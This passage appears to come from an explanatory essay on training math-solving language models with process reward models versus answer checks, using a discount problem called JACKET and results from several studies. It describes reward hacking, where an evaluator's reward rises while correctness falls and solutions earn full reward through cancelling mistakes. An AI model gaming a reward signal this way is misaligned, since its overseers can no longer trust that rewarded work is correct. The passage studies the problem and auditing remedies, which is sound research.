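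In one of their examples, James needs paper to go around a 20-by-15-foot rectangle. The solver trained only on answers misread the problem and calculated the area, 300 square feet, while the solvers trained on steps alone and on the 90% mixture calculated the perimeter, 70 feet.

However, on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of solutions from the solver rewarded only for steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% when only answers were rewarded and 60% with the 90% mixture. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

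Mixtures with a learned PRM have done less well. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), which uses problems with figures, adding the PRM's average score to the answer reward gave lower accuracy than the answer reward alone. The paper's alternative uses the PRM only to reduce the reward for right answers:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right answer, no sharp drop in the step scores}\\ 1-\gamma & \text{right answer, with a sharp drop}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

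A JACKET solution that ends at 96 then earns nothing, even if the PRM approves every line.

### How far checking the answer solves the problem

These results support the reply that an answer check contains the damage. However many misreadings the PRM overlooks, a program that compares 96 with the answer key will still give the solution zero. Answer checkers also tend to make the less dangerous kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematical answers rule-based checkers accept are right, and that the checkers err mainly by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats.

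But an answer check provides no training signal when every attempt fails. Before training, the smaller solver in the VeriGate experiments failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems. If all the attempts at JACKET end at 96, they all get zero, and VeriGate uses the PRM's scores to determine which steps to reinforce. The PRM then has the most influence on the problems that the solver misreads most consistently. Even so, the full method did slightly better than the answer check alone on GSM8K (72.1%) and MATH-500 (41.6%), so a fallible PRM can still be useful in this limited role.

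An answer check also rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning, the problem that first led researchers to score steps. Suppose a solver misreads the discount in JACKET as 25% and also calculates it as a percentage of the sale price. It gets $0.25 \times 80 = 20$ and $80 + 20 = 100$. The two mistakes cancel out, so the solution earns full reward even though its method would fail with most other numbers.

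Proofs and new problems may have no answer key. Moya and colleagues show that without one, the training record alone isn't enough to identify which approved solutions are wrong. Suppose an evaluator approves both 96 and 100 for JACKET. The record of solutions and rewards would be the same whichever answer was right, so no program that uses only this record can determine which one is, even if more of the same evaluator's verdicts are added.

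Their remedy is to audit some of the approved solutions and use the results to correct training. In their experiments with a language model, the evaluator's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline. Even a small audit can reveal a serious problem. In the invented example at the start of this section, a random sample of 100 approved solutions would contain about 19 misreadings, which an auditor could find by comparing each solution with the problem instead of only checking the calculations.
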